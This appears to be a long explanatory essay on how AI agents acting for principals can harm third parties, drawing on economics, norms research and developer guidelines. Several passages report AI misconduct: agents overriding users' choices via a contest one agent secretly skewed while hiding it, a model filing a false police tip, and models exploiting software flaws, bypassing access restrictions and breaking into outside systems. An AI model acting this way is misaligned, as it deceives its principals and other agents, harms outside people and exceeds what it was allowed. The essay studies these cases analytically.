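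In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents reached their truce by holding a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust won, and the other two handed the program over to it, abandoning what their users had asked for. The contest wasn't entirely fair, because the Rust agent had looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. Its private reasoning included a warning not to let the others notice.

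The choice of language belonged to the users, but the agents made it for them based on a skewed test. Two of the three users were bound to be disappointed either way, since the program couldn't be in three languages at once. The contest was still far better than sabotage, and the winning version may well have been the best one. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic's figure of 98% counts both kinds of truce, so it measures how often the agents made peace, whether or not their principals kept control.

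### Players left out of a trade

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The players valued the chips differently and didn't know one another's values. On each turn, one player made an offer to the other two, and if both accepted, chance decided which of them got the trade. A player could therefore accept a good trade but lose it to the other player, and the chips they wanted might then be gone.

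In some of the games, players could let an AI agent bargain for them. Those who never used it to make offers did 21.6% better, on average, than players in earlier groups that had no AI. If the agents caused this difference, they helped these players, perhaps by proposing more valuable trades than people usually do. However, the difference isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players also chose whether to use the agent, so the best bargainers may have preferred to play without it.

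The result doesn't show how a trade affects the player left out of it. People who made their own offers also took part in many trades, and they may have gained more from those than they lost from being left out of others. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to calculate how much the third player could still gain just before and just after each trade.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

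The incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026 affected real organisations, but they involved agents acting alone rather than making deals with each other. In the most widely reported one, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that ran the Claude sellers in Lee's markets, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

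According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form and suggested that it might have information about one of the cases. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the model wrote that it had seen someone matching "the description" in the area, and left the name and contact fields blank. The police learned about the tip more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time, given a grieving family false hope or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

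Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The agents fighting over the programming language did much the same, but their obstacles were other agents.

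Four earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, during security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

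Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. That is fairly good evidence about break-ins, but a search for unauthorised access wouldn't be expected to detect the harms in the pricing experiments, which an agent can cause simply by no longer cutting its price.

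## Making an agent weigh harm to others

An agent that does exactly what its principal wants will harm other people whenever the principal gains from the harm and doesn't mind it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system perfectly aligned with the organisation operating it can still produce bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. One example is a trading bot that follows the letter of financial regulations while violating the spirit of market rules. The truck agents also do what their principals want. They settle on the six runs that earn their principals the most, and more skilful agents would settle on the same runs sooner.

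A loyal agent protects the households only as much as its principal cares about them. If the shipper's owner lived on the road, a faithful agent would ask for fewer trucks. If the principal doesn't care about the households, somebody has to make the agent weigh the harm to them anyway.

### A weight on other people's losses

The simplest way is to subtract some fraction *w* of the harm from the parties' own gain:

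objective = private surplus − *w* × harm to others = 12*q* − *q*² − 8*wq*

The agents ignore the households at *w* = 0 and weigh households' losses equally with their principals' gains at *w* = 1. As *q* increases, the private surplus rises at a rate of 12 − 2*q* per run and the weighted harm at a rate of 8*w*. The objective is at its maximum when these rates are equal, at *q* = 6 − 4*w*.

| Weight (*w*) | Runs a week | Private surplus | Harm to households | Social surplus |
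| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 48 | −12 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agents give partial weight to harm to others, society ends up as well off as it would be with no contract. A weight of 1, which counts that harm in full, brings society to the optimum. Above 1, the agents start to turn down runs that are worth more than the lost sleep.

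A small weight on harm to others helps the households much more than it hurts the parties. For weights up to 1.5, the parties lose 16*w*² and the households save 32*w*, where *w* is the weight. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.25 therefore saves the households 8 while the parties lose 1. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 also saves the households 8, but the parties lose 7.

The formula treats the two agents as one. If each has its own weight, the weights add up, because the gains from a deal have to outweigh both agents' concern about the harm. One agent with a weight of 1 is enough to reduce the number of trucks to two. If both have a weight of 1, the harm is counted twice and no trucks run. Two developers could therefore overshoot if each builds in the amount of concern that would be right for one agent alone. The agents would avoid this if they also counted each other's gains in full, since both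 would then be maximising the social surplus.

### Rewards that include other agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so researchers can change what it takes into account by changing the reward. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes et al., 2018) borrowed an idea economists had used to explain human generosity. Some agents in the study lost reward when they did better than others (advantageous inequity aversion), and some when they did worse (disadvantageous inequity aversion).

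In one game, the group earned nothing unless somebody cleaned up waste, and cleaning earned the cleaner nothing. In groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two consistently did the cleaning and the group earned a large total. This worked only if enough agents in the group disliked being ahead. Agents that disliked being behind could sustain cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors. The extra reward signal stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it.

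Those games are social dilemmas, but the same trait does little for people outside the game, like the households. Suppose the two companies act as one and subtract from their gain half the gap between themselves and the average household. At six runs, they have 36 and each household has −4.8, so the gap is 40.8 and they are left with 15.6. At five runs, the gap is 39 and they are left with 15.5, so they stay at six. The trait has little effect because averaging counts ten sleepless households as one, most of the gap is the companies' own profit, and the households can't punish anyone.

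In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), the agent instead projects its own kinds of reward onto others. It doesn't need to know what they want, but it has to assume that they value much the same things. A freight agent rewarded for deliveries might wrongly conclude that people like having trucks outside. The paper suggests combining the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, such as neighbours buying thicker windows. *Be Considerate* (2021), by Parand Alamdari and colleagues, also brought other agents' welfare into reinforcement learning to avoid side effects.

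### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers of language models now describe the behaviour they want in prose and train the models to follow it. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is Anthropic's current document, published in January 2026. It defines principals as those "whose instructions Claude should give weight to" and distinguishes them from those "whose interests Claude should give weight to", such as third parties. If a principal's instructions conflict with a third party's interests, Claude is meant to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

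The document lists considerations rather than giving a number for *w*. They include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. Under it, Claude should take care with actions that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", which describes the night trucks well. But the document generally treats harm that a principal asked for as less serious than harm Claude starts on its own, and harm done through somebody else as less serious than direct harm. The shipper asked for the trucks and the carrier's drivers make the noise, so the shipper's agent could discount the households' loss twice.

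How many runs a Claude agent should accept depends on which passage of its guidance one applies. In a conflict with third parties, Claude must try to act "in a way that is most beneficial", which implies two runs. Under another passage, it should avoid actions whose risks *clearly* outweigh their benefits. The gain and the harm are both 32 at four runs, so agents that earned as much as they could under this second rule would make at least four, leaving much of the harm in place. They might make a fifth if a harm of 40 doesn't clearly outweigh a gain of 35.

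Askell and colleagues also forbid Claude to do a worse job while implying that it is doing its best. A Claude agent that holds out for two runs must therefore tell the shipper that it isn't seeking the most profitable contract.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The other values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so the households seem to count under both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions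 don't explicitly address". A freight order that doesn't mention the neighbours would be one such situation.

The revision also changed "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level principle, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a user-level one, which users can override (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. Under a separate root-level rule, the model must "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even in an apparent simulation. This rule seems meant to prevent incidents like the Claude models' break-ins during security tests.

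These documents describe what the developers intend, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match that intent. Lee's profit-only pricing experiment isn't a good test of the documents, and the Claude model it used was older than the constitution.

### Obeying the law against instructions

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines such an agent as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of laws as if they applied to it as they do to a human. An agent intrinsically motivated to obey the law does so whether or not its principal wants it to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, are particularly concerned with government. They want verification that agents will obey the law, "even when instructed not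 to", before officials entrust them with public power.

The advantage for third parties is that a legislature, rather than the developer or the agent, decides how much their losses count. If the law allowed two night runs on the road, law-following agents would refuse to arrange six, even if both principals asked and nobody was checking. But if the law says nothing about night freight, the households get no protection. Buyers would get only partial protection. Law-following pricing agents would refuse to make an explicit price agreement, but matching a rival's published price is usually legal, so the high prices in Lee's markets could largely continue.

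Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last. Supporters of law-following AI are also fairly cautious. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

### Harm the agent cannot see

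A freight agent knows about rates and delivery times but probably nothing about how people sleep, so it can't put the right figure for the harm into its objective. A rough figure still helps. Suppose the agents have a weight of 1 but believe each run does the households 6 in total harm, when the true figure is 8. They choose three runs, and the social surplus is 3, compared with 4 if they had the right figure. If they believe the harm is 4, they choose four runs and the surplus is 0, which is still better than the −12 that results from ignoring the harm.

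The bigger worry is that the errors will be systematic. A shipper that wants six runs can leave the houses out of its instructions, and an agent that assumes no harm unless it hears of some will then book all six. The agent could look at a map or ask the local council, but that takes time, and households that know the agent is listening have a reason to exaggerate. Inferring harm from behaviour can also mislead, because a family that has given up complaining may look content. Edelman and colleagues argue that people's choices reflect things like social pressure and addiction as well as what they value.

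### Disagreement about the weight

The shipper would want *w* to be 0, and the households might want it to be 2. A developer that trains one weight into a widely used model settles many such disputes without being asked. The revised Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants or what future society should choose.

But setting the weight to zero is also a decision about whose losses matter, and hardly anyone would defend it as a general rule. People also don't need to agree on an exact weight, because any weight from 0.75 to 1.25 gives a social surplus of at least 3 out of a possible 4.

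The effect of *w* also depends on how the agents measure harm. A household might demand 1.5 to put up with a run but would pay only 0.8 to avoid one. If the agents use 1.5, a weight of 1 stops the trucks completely. People who give the households the same weight can therefore disagree about whether any trucks should run, because they disagree about who has a right to what. Leaving that to the law is reasonable, but Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades.

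### Many small harms

Suppose six shippers each book one of the six runs. Each household loses 0.8 from each run, so an agent that ignores losses below 1 per person will ignore this one, even though each household loses 4.8 from the six runs together. The remedy is to add up the losses before deciding whether they are negligible. The ten households together lose 8 from each run, so agents that give harm to others a weight of 1 would go ahead with only the two runs worth 11 and 9.

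Adding up individual harms doesn't always work. Suppose all six trucks pass on the same night, any three are enough to ruin everyone's sleep, and more make no difference. The six trucks together do all the damage, but cancelling just one would help nobody. An agent that considers only the harm its own truck adds would therefore not cancel, however much weight it gives that harm. Each agent would have to ask what would happen if every agent in its position made the same choice. Copies of one model may be well placed to do this, since they tend to make the same choices. Askell and colleagues reason this way about honesty, arguing that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all of them.

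### Losing work to a less scrupulous agent

With a weight of 1, the shipper and the carrier lose 16 of their 36, or 44%, so they may well look for agents without such a weight. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) relied on competitive pressure to protect users, trusting that developers who restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". The same pressure works against a developer whose restrictions protect the neighbours, because the neighbours aren't its customers. Training can add to the problem. El and Zou found that models trained to win over audiences mostly became more deceptive.

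The principal whose agent weighs harm to others doesn't necessarily bear the lost profit. Suppose only the shipper's agent has a weight of 1 and neither company can trade with anyone else. The agent counts the households' loss of 16 as its own, so it won't accept two runs unless the shipper gains at least 16 from them. If the agents split the remaining 4 equally, the shipper gets 18, the same as half of the original 36, and the carrier gets 2. The shipper loses nothing, so only the carrier has a reason to look for another customer. The households receive no money.

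If it finds one that wants six runs, the households are no better off than before. Askell and colleagues say that how much a harm should count depends partly on the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions. That is sensible when someone asks for freely available information. In a competitive market, however, an agent could use the same reasoning to accept six runs on the grounds that somebody else would provide them anyway.

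Even with competition, agents can give some weight to harm to others. If replacing their agents would cost the two companies 4, they would accept any weight up to 0.5, and a weight of 0.5 saves the households 16. If all the available agents had the same weight, the companies would gain nothing by switching. But no single developer can ensure that, and a company with a downloadable model can retrain it to ignore the neighbours.

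## Norms as a restraint among people

A carrier with a considerate agent would lose less work to ruthless competitors if its customers thought badly of carriers that wake people up. Social norms can create this kind of pressure. In most trades, people follow some rules that no court enforces, such as not poaching a colleague's clients. They do so partly because they expect others to follow the same rules and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't.

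### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people prefer and expect. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains, she treats them as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it, provided that:

- they expect enough of the others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and
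- they believe enough of the others think they ought to follow it, and may penalise them if they don't (a normative expectation).

A carrier that keeps its trucks off the road on Sundays just because it always has is following a habit, which doesn't depend on what other carriers do. Driving on the right is a convention. Drivers do it because others do, and once they expect that, nobody is tempted to drive on the left. A social norm usually requires people to give something up. If carriers kept to two night runs because they expected other carriers to do the same and to shun those who didn't, the limit would be a social norm. A carrier that kept to two runs even when everyone else ran six would be acting on a moral conviction.

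The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) notes that norms can influence behaviour without anyone writing them down. Some norms also appear in law, which has a text and officials to enforce it.

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, argues that social norms turn mixed-motive games into coordination games. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents who both choose X get 3 each, and one who switches to Y gets 4. If a norm against switching costs the switcher 2 in lost reputation, switching brings only 2, so neither agent wants to leave (X, X). But (Y, Y) is still an equilibrium, because an agent who chooses X alone gets 0 instead of 1. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects of the other. A norm can therefore collapse quickly once people stop believing that others follow it.

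### When exclusion is enough of a threat

Suppose the local freight trade has a norm of no more than two night runs a week, and nobody will ever again do business with a shipper and carrier caught breaking it. The pair earns 20 a week by keeping to the norm and 36 by running six trucks, so one week of cheating brings in an extra 16.

Against that, the pair risks losing 20 a week from the following week onwards. Let *p* be the probability that the others find out, and let *d* be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of profit a week from now. The lost profits are worth 20*d* + 20*d*² + 20*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 20*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to two runs pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

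*p* × 20*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 16, or *dp*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.8

*d* must be at least 0.44 if the others always find out, and at least 0.76 if they find out one time in four. The same condition applies to a pair that plans to cheat every week until somebody notices.

These conditions are easy to meet. A business that discounts the future by 5% a year has a weekly discount factor of about 0.999, so a detection chance of less than one in 1,000 would be enough to deter it. Impatience is therefore unlikely to be the reason the norm fails.

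The weak assumption is that exclusion costs the pair all their income. If they could still earn 15 a week from customers who don't care about the norm, they would lose only 5 a week, and *d* would have to be at least 0.76 for them to stop at two runs, even if detection were certain. If they could still earn 20 or more, they wouldn't stop at two runs however patient they were.

### Groups whose members rarely meet twice

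Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that exclusion works well in small groups, where members can see each other's behavior. In a large group, the person who was cheated may have no chance to retaliate. If 100 shippers and 100 carriers paired up at random every week, a shipper would wait about two years, on average, to meet the same carrier again.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that cooperation can survive in such a community even if people know only their own experience. In the paper's first arrangement, anyone who gets cheated starts cheating everyone they meet. One cheat becomes two, then perhaps four, until the original cheat can't find an honest partner. Fear of setting this off keeps people honest. The arrangement is fragile because a single misunderstanding can also start the cheating.

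Kandori's other arrangement gives each person a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes systematically with their conduct. A community with such labels can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if its members are patient enough. The labels can also give members a reason to punish others when doing so is against their own immediate interest. For example, a shipper that refuses to hire a blacklisted carrier may have to pay more for another one, but it has a reason to refuse if hiring the carrier would get the shipper blacklisted too.

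Neither arrangement does much for the ten households by itself. Cheating starts to spread when a trader is cheated, and running six trucks at night doesn't cheat any trader. Labels could protect the households if carriers had to limit night runs to stay in good standing. But labels can sustain only outcomes that benefit the traders, who earn 36 from six runs and 20 from two. The traders could just as well use labels to blacklist carriers that turn down night work.

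### Whether observers pay to punish

The households can't exclude a carrier they don't do business with, so they need someone else to object on their behalf. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran experiments with students in Zurich, published in 2004, to test whether people with nothing at stake would do this.

In one experiment, a player with 100 points could give up to half of them to a second player who had none. A third player, the observer, had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first player, who lost 3 points for each point spent. An observer who cared only about money would never have punished anyone, but for each gift level below 50, about 60% of the 22 observers were willing to punish. When the first player gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, so the first player lost 42.

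The player who gave nothing still earned more, averaging 58 points instead of the 50 left after an equal split. A further experiment compared punishment by observers with punishment by the people who had received too little. For every 10 points a player held back, the victims took away 13.6 and the observers about 6. Only the victims' punishment made selfishness unprofitable, which is a problem for third parties who can't punish anyone themselves.

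Fehr and Fischbacher also let observers watch a prisoner's dilemma. When one player cooperated and the other didn't, 46% of the 24 observers punished the defector. The average penalty was 10 points, about what the defector had gained by not cooperating. If both players defected, 21% of observers punished them, and much more lightly. The observers almost never punished two players who cooperated. Cooperation hurt nobody in that game, so the result doesn't show how observers would treat two petrol stations that cooperated to keep prices high at drivers' expense. An observer who punished defectors there too would punish the station that cut its price.

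All of these observers knew who had done what and were given money they could spend on punishment. But people who hear a truck at three in the morning often don't know whose it is.

People who behave well can also be punished. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on an experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, who played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens a round. Each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing it cost the giver 0.6 tokens and gained the group 0.6 overall. Players could then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

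In every city, some players punished others who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, players also spent heavily on punishing members who had contributed as much as they had or more. Such punishment was more common in places with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Some players may have punished high contributors in revenge for earlier rounds, and some may have resented people who made the others look bad. Competitors might likewise resent a carrier that publicly stopped at two runs.

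### How people treat a bystander

Some people avoid harming others even without a threat of punishment. In 2015, Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published an experiment in which buyers and sellers could trade either of two products, each worth 50 to the buyer. One cost nothing to make but took 60 from a bystander, who made no decisions. The other cost 10 to make and harmed nobody. Trading the harmful product therefore left the three people 10 worse off in total, while trading the harmless one left them 40 better off. Buyers and sellers who cared only about their own earnings would always have traded the harmful product.

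*Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2022) used the same market as earlier studies and gives their results. The harmless product had 44% and 48% of the market in two studies in Switzerland, and 16% in China. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication from 2019. That study also found that whether the harm fell on one person or was spread over several made only a slight difference.

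Even among the Swiss participants, who were the more considerate group, more than half of the trades harmed somebody, although a sacrifice of 10 would have spared the bystander 60. Restraint would prevent less harm relative to the sacrifice on the truck route, where the parties would have to give up 16 to spare the households 32.

Bystanders did worse in a bribery experiment in Bonn. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) paired each "firm" with an "official" for 30 rounds, although the instructions used neither word. The firm could send the official up to 9 units, and the official received three times as much. The official then chose between two options, one of which gave the firm 20 more and the official 6 less than the other. The official was free to choose either option, whatever the firm had sent. If the firm sent a typical payment of 6 and the official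 chose the option that favoured the firm, each gained 12, after subtracting the small fee the firm paid to make an offer.

In one version, the favour harmed nobody, while in another it took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the room, a total of 48, or about twice what the pair gained. Officials granted the favour about equally often in both versions, in 64.5% of rounds when it was harmless and 65.0% when it was harmful.

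Several features of the design may have made the victims easy to ignore. Participants did not learn how much damage the other pairs had done, everyone was a culprit as well as a victim, and the neutral wording did not suggest that anything was wrong. In a later game, Barr and Serra presented the payments as petty bribes, and participants offered fewer of them when the harm to others was high.

Abbink and colleagues also added a 0.3% chance, each time an official accepted a payment, that both players would lose everything and have to stop playing. Even if the official accepted a payment in all 30 rounds, the pair had less than a 9% chance of being caught, but favours fell to 43.8% of rounds. The experimenters imposed this penalty, so it resembles a legal penalty more than a norm. The result still suggests that, at least among strangers in a laboratory, a small risk of exclusion can reduce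 such favours more than concern for the victims does.

### Commons and cattle

Outside the laboratory, communities have used norms to restrain their members for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that people shared. In her 1990 book on the subject, she listed eight features of the arrangements that lasted:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
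- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let the users make their own rules.
- In larger systems, small groups of users belong to bigger organisations.

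One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village with shared summer pastures. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it tied each family's use of the pasture to the size of its own land. The official who imposed the fines kept half the money, so he had a reason to count the cows. Törbel's rules were written and carried fines, which places them somewhere between norms and law, but the people who used the pasture made and enforced them.

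Robert Ellickson, a legal scholar, studied a less formal case among ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California. Coase had used straying cattle to show how people might bargain over legal rights, and Ellickson went to see how real neighbours handled the problem. In some parts of the county a rancher was liable for damage his cattle did on unfenced land, but in others he generally wasn't.

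Ellickson found that the law made little difference to how neighbours settled damage done by stray animals. They agreed that an owner should control his animals, whatever the law was in their part of the county. They put up with minor damage and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favour. If a rancher didn't do his share, they complained to him, then gossiped about him, and in extreme cases threatened to harm his animals or did so. They rarely demanded money and almost never sued.

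From this and other cases, Ellickson concluded that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. The Shasta County norm protected the victims of straying cattle because they were also neighbours, who would meet the rancher again, could damage his reputation, and might need his forgiveness when their own animals got out. The households have no such relationship with the shipper or the carrier.

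### Norms that protect only insiders

Ellickson's conclusion is about a group's own members, and the same norms may harm outsiders. Bicchieri's definition doesn't require a norm to benefit outsiders either. If petrol station owners keep their prices high because each expects the others to do so and to be angry at anyone who doesn't, their loyalty to each other is a social norm, as is the loyalty of police officers who cover up a colleague's violence. Bowles and Gintis (2001), in *Social Capital and Community Governance*, count people's readiness to follow their community's norms, and to punish anyone who breaks them, as part of social capital, and the members of a well-run cartel are ready to do both.

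The cartel's norm may even be easier to sustain than one that protects the households. When both stations keep their prices high, each earns 3 a week. A station that undercuts the other earns 1 more for a week, but if the other notices and cuts its price for good, each then earns 1 a week, 2 less than before. The same calculation as for the trucks gives *dp*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.5. If detection is certain, *d* needs to be only 0.33, compared with 0.44 for the trucks.

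The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the two examples. The cartel also has two practical advantages. Each station can read the other's price from the road, whereas a shipper in another town won't hear the trucks. Punishing a competitor that cuts its price also costs a station nothing, because the station then earns more by cutting its own price too.

Loyalty between partners can also override a norm such as honesty. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. The first player rolled and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported their own number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7% of rounds on average. The pairs in the study reported a match in 81.5%, compared with 55% for people who played both roles alone.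 In another version, the second player earned €1 whatever happened, so only the first gained from a match. These pairs still reported matches in about 41% of rounds, so some people were willing to lie only to benefit their partner.

The size of the effect varies a good deal. A 2017 replication found a similar but weaker pattern. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026), participants played with a computer that they believed was a person. They reported significantly more matches than honest players would only when a match also brought a small donation to charity. The money in the German experiment came from the researchers' budget, and people may mind taking that less than taking a bystander's money. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a review of many such experiments, reports that groups are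 more honest when they believe their lies harm others.

Norms in the field often have the same limits. Törbel's villagers agreed in 1483 that an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the shared pastures or the timber. Clear boundaries are the first feature on Ostrom's list, and here they helped the pasture last by keeping people out. Ellickson also studied whalers, who had effective norms about which ship owned a harpooned whale but none limiting the total catch. Such a limit would mostly have benefited later generations of whalers.

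### How outsiders gain standing

Groups sometimes come to treat an outsider's loss as a reason for their members to hold back. The 2022 experiments by Bartling and colleagues are some of the best evidence on what causes this. Before trading began, participants had eight minutes to discuss in an online chat whether trading the harmful product was socially appropriate. The table shows the harmless product's share of the market afterwards.

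| Discussion before trading | Switzerland | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone, before learning their roles | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone, after learning their roles | 87% | 49% |
| Buyers and sellers only | 92% | 37% |

The discussion worked best when people didn't yet know whether they would be buyers, sellers or bystanders. Any of them could have become the victim, much as any rancher in Shasta County might be next to find cattle in his field. The discussion worked almost as well even when the bystanders took no part in it. In China their absence may have weakened the effect, but the difference could be due to chance.

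Discussion worked partly by changing what people expected of one another. In a later study by the same team, participants who had joined a discussion were more likely to believe that others cared about trading responsibly and would do so. These are the two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's definition. When participants could skip the discussion or leave early, most still joined, but the discussion had no effect on the market. Participants in this version saw fewer arguments for the harmless product than those in any other. A voluntary meeting about night trucks might fail in the same way.

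A neutral invitation to discuss the market also worked, so the chat's wording isn't the whole explanation. But the bystanders were fellow students in the same laboratory, assigned to that role at random. The effect was similar when the harm fell on a charity that plants trees in poor countries, which suggests that victims don't have to be nearby. The experiments lasted about two hours, so they don't show whether the restraint would hold in a company that faces the temptation every week for years.

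Outsiders can also gain standing without taking part in any discussion, if people the insiders depend on care about them. Bartling and colleagues give the example of Wakker Dier, a Dutch animal welfare group that campaigned against the farming of fast-growing chickens. The group told consumers about the birds' living conditions, then used consumers' concern to pressure supermarkets. By 2021, firms had agreed to stop this kind of farming altogether.

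On the truck route, this kind of pressure would have to be fairly strong. If the companies can keep running six trucks during a boycott, the boycott has to cost them more than 16 a week before two runs become the better choice. A supermarket might easily lose that much if some of its regular shoppers left. A company that ships machine parts probably wouldn't, since the people on the road buy nothing from it and its customers may never learn which route the parts took.

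## Norms as a restraint among AI agents

If AI agents book the trucks through a shared platform, the platform can record every route, including those that customers would otherwise never learn about. Other agents could then refuse to deal with carriers whose trucks wake people up. Whether they do depends on which norms they follow and where those norms come from. A designer can write norms into the agents' programs or instructions, but norms can also emerge as agents adjust to one another and settle on a pattern that nobody wrote.

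### Early work on artificial norms

The computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied both kinds in the 1990s. They called a designed norm a social law, a restriction on the agents' actions that the designer fixes before the system runs. For example, robots that share a grid of lanes might have to travel one way along each lane, so they would take longer routes but never meet head-on. Shoham and Tennenholtz also simulated agents that met at random and kept choosing whichever action had recently earned them the most. These populations could settle on a shared convention without a designer.

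A social law would solve the night-truck problem if one company built both agents and wrote a limit of two runs into them. It works less well when rival companies build the agents and each wants its own to be exempt.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn norms from seeing one another punished. In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get twice the reward from red berries, and the other half from green. Agents can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for a while, and a target zapped again soon afterwards loses 10 points.

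Every agent uses a public record of who zapped whom, and what the target had been doing, to learn to predict which behaviour the group would punish. It earns a small bonus for zapping when it expects the group to disapprove of the target's behaviour, and loses points for zapping when it doesn't.

Groups of these agents were more likely to agree on a colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the cost of the punishments. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those that planted nothing, they learned to approve of blue and kept the norm going. The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears first. Since a population can get stuck with a norm its own members dislike, it is unlikely, except by luck, to find one that suits third parties, who can't punish the agents.

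### Shared resources

Language-model agents can also discuss what they should do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses such discussion in GovSim, the benchmark in which most models ruined a shared resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

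To test how robust the agents' norms were, Piatti and colleagues had four agents using GPT-4o, the best model at the time, manage the resource for three months before a newcomer joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource survived the year in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the catch was much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a great deal at first, and the others persuaded it to take less even though they had no way to punish it.

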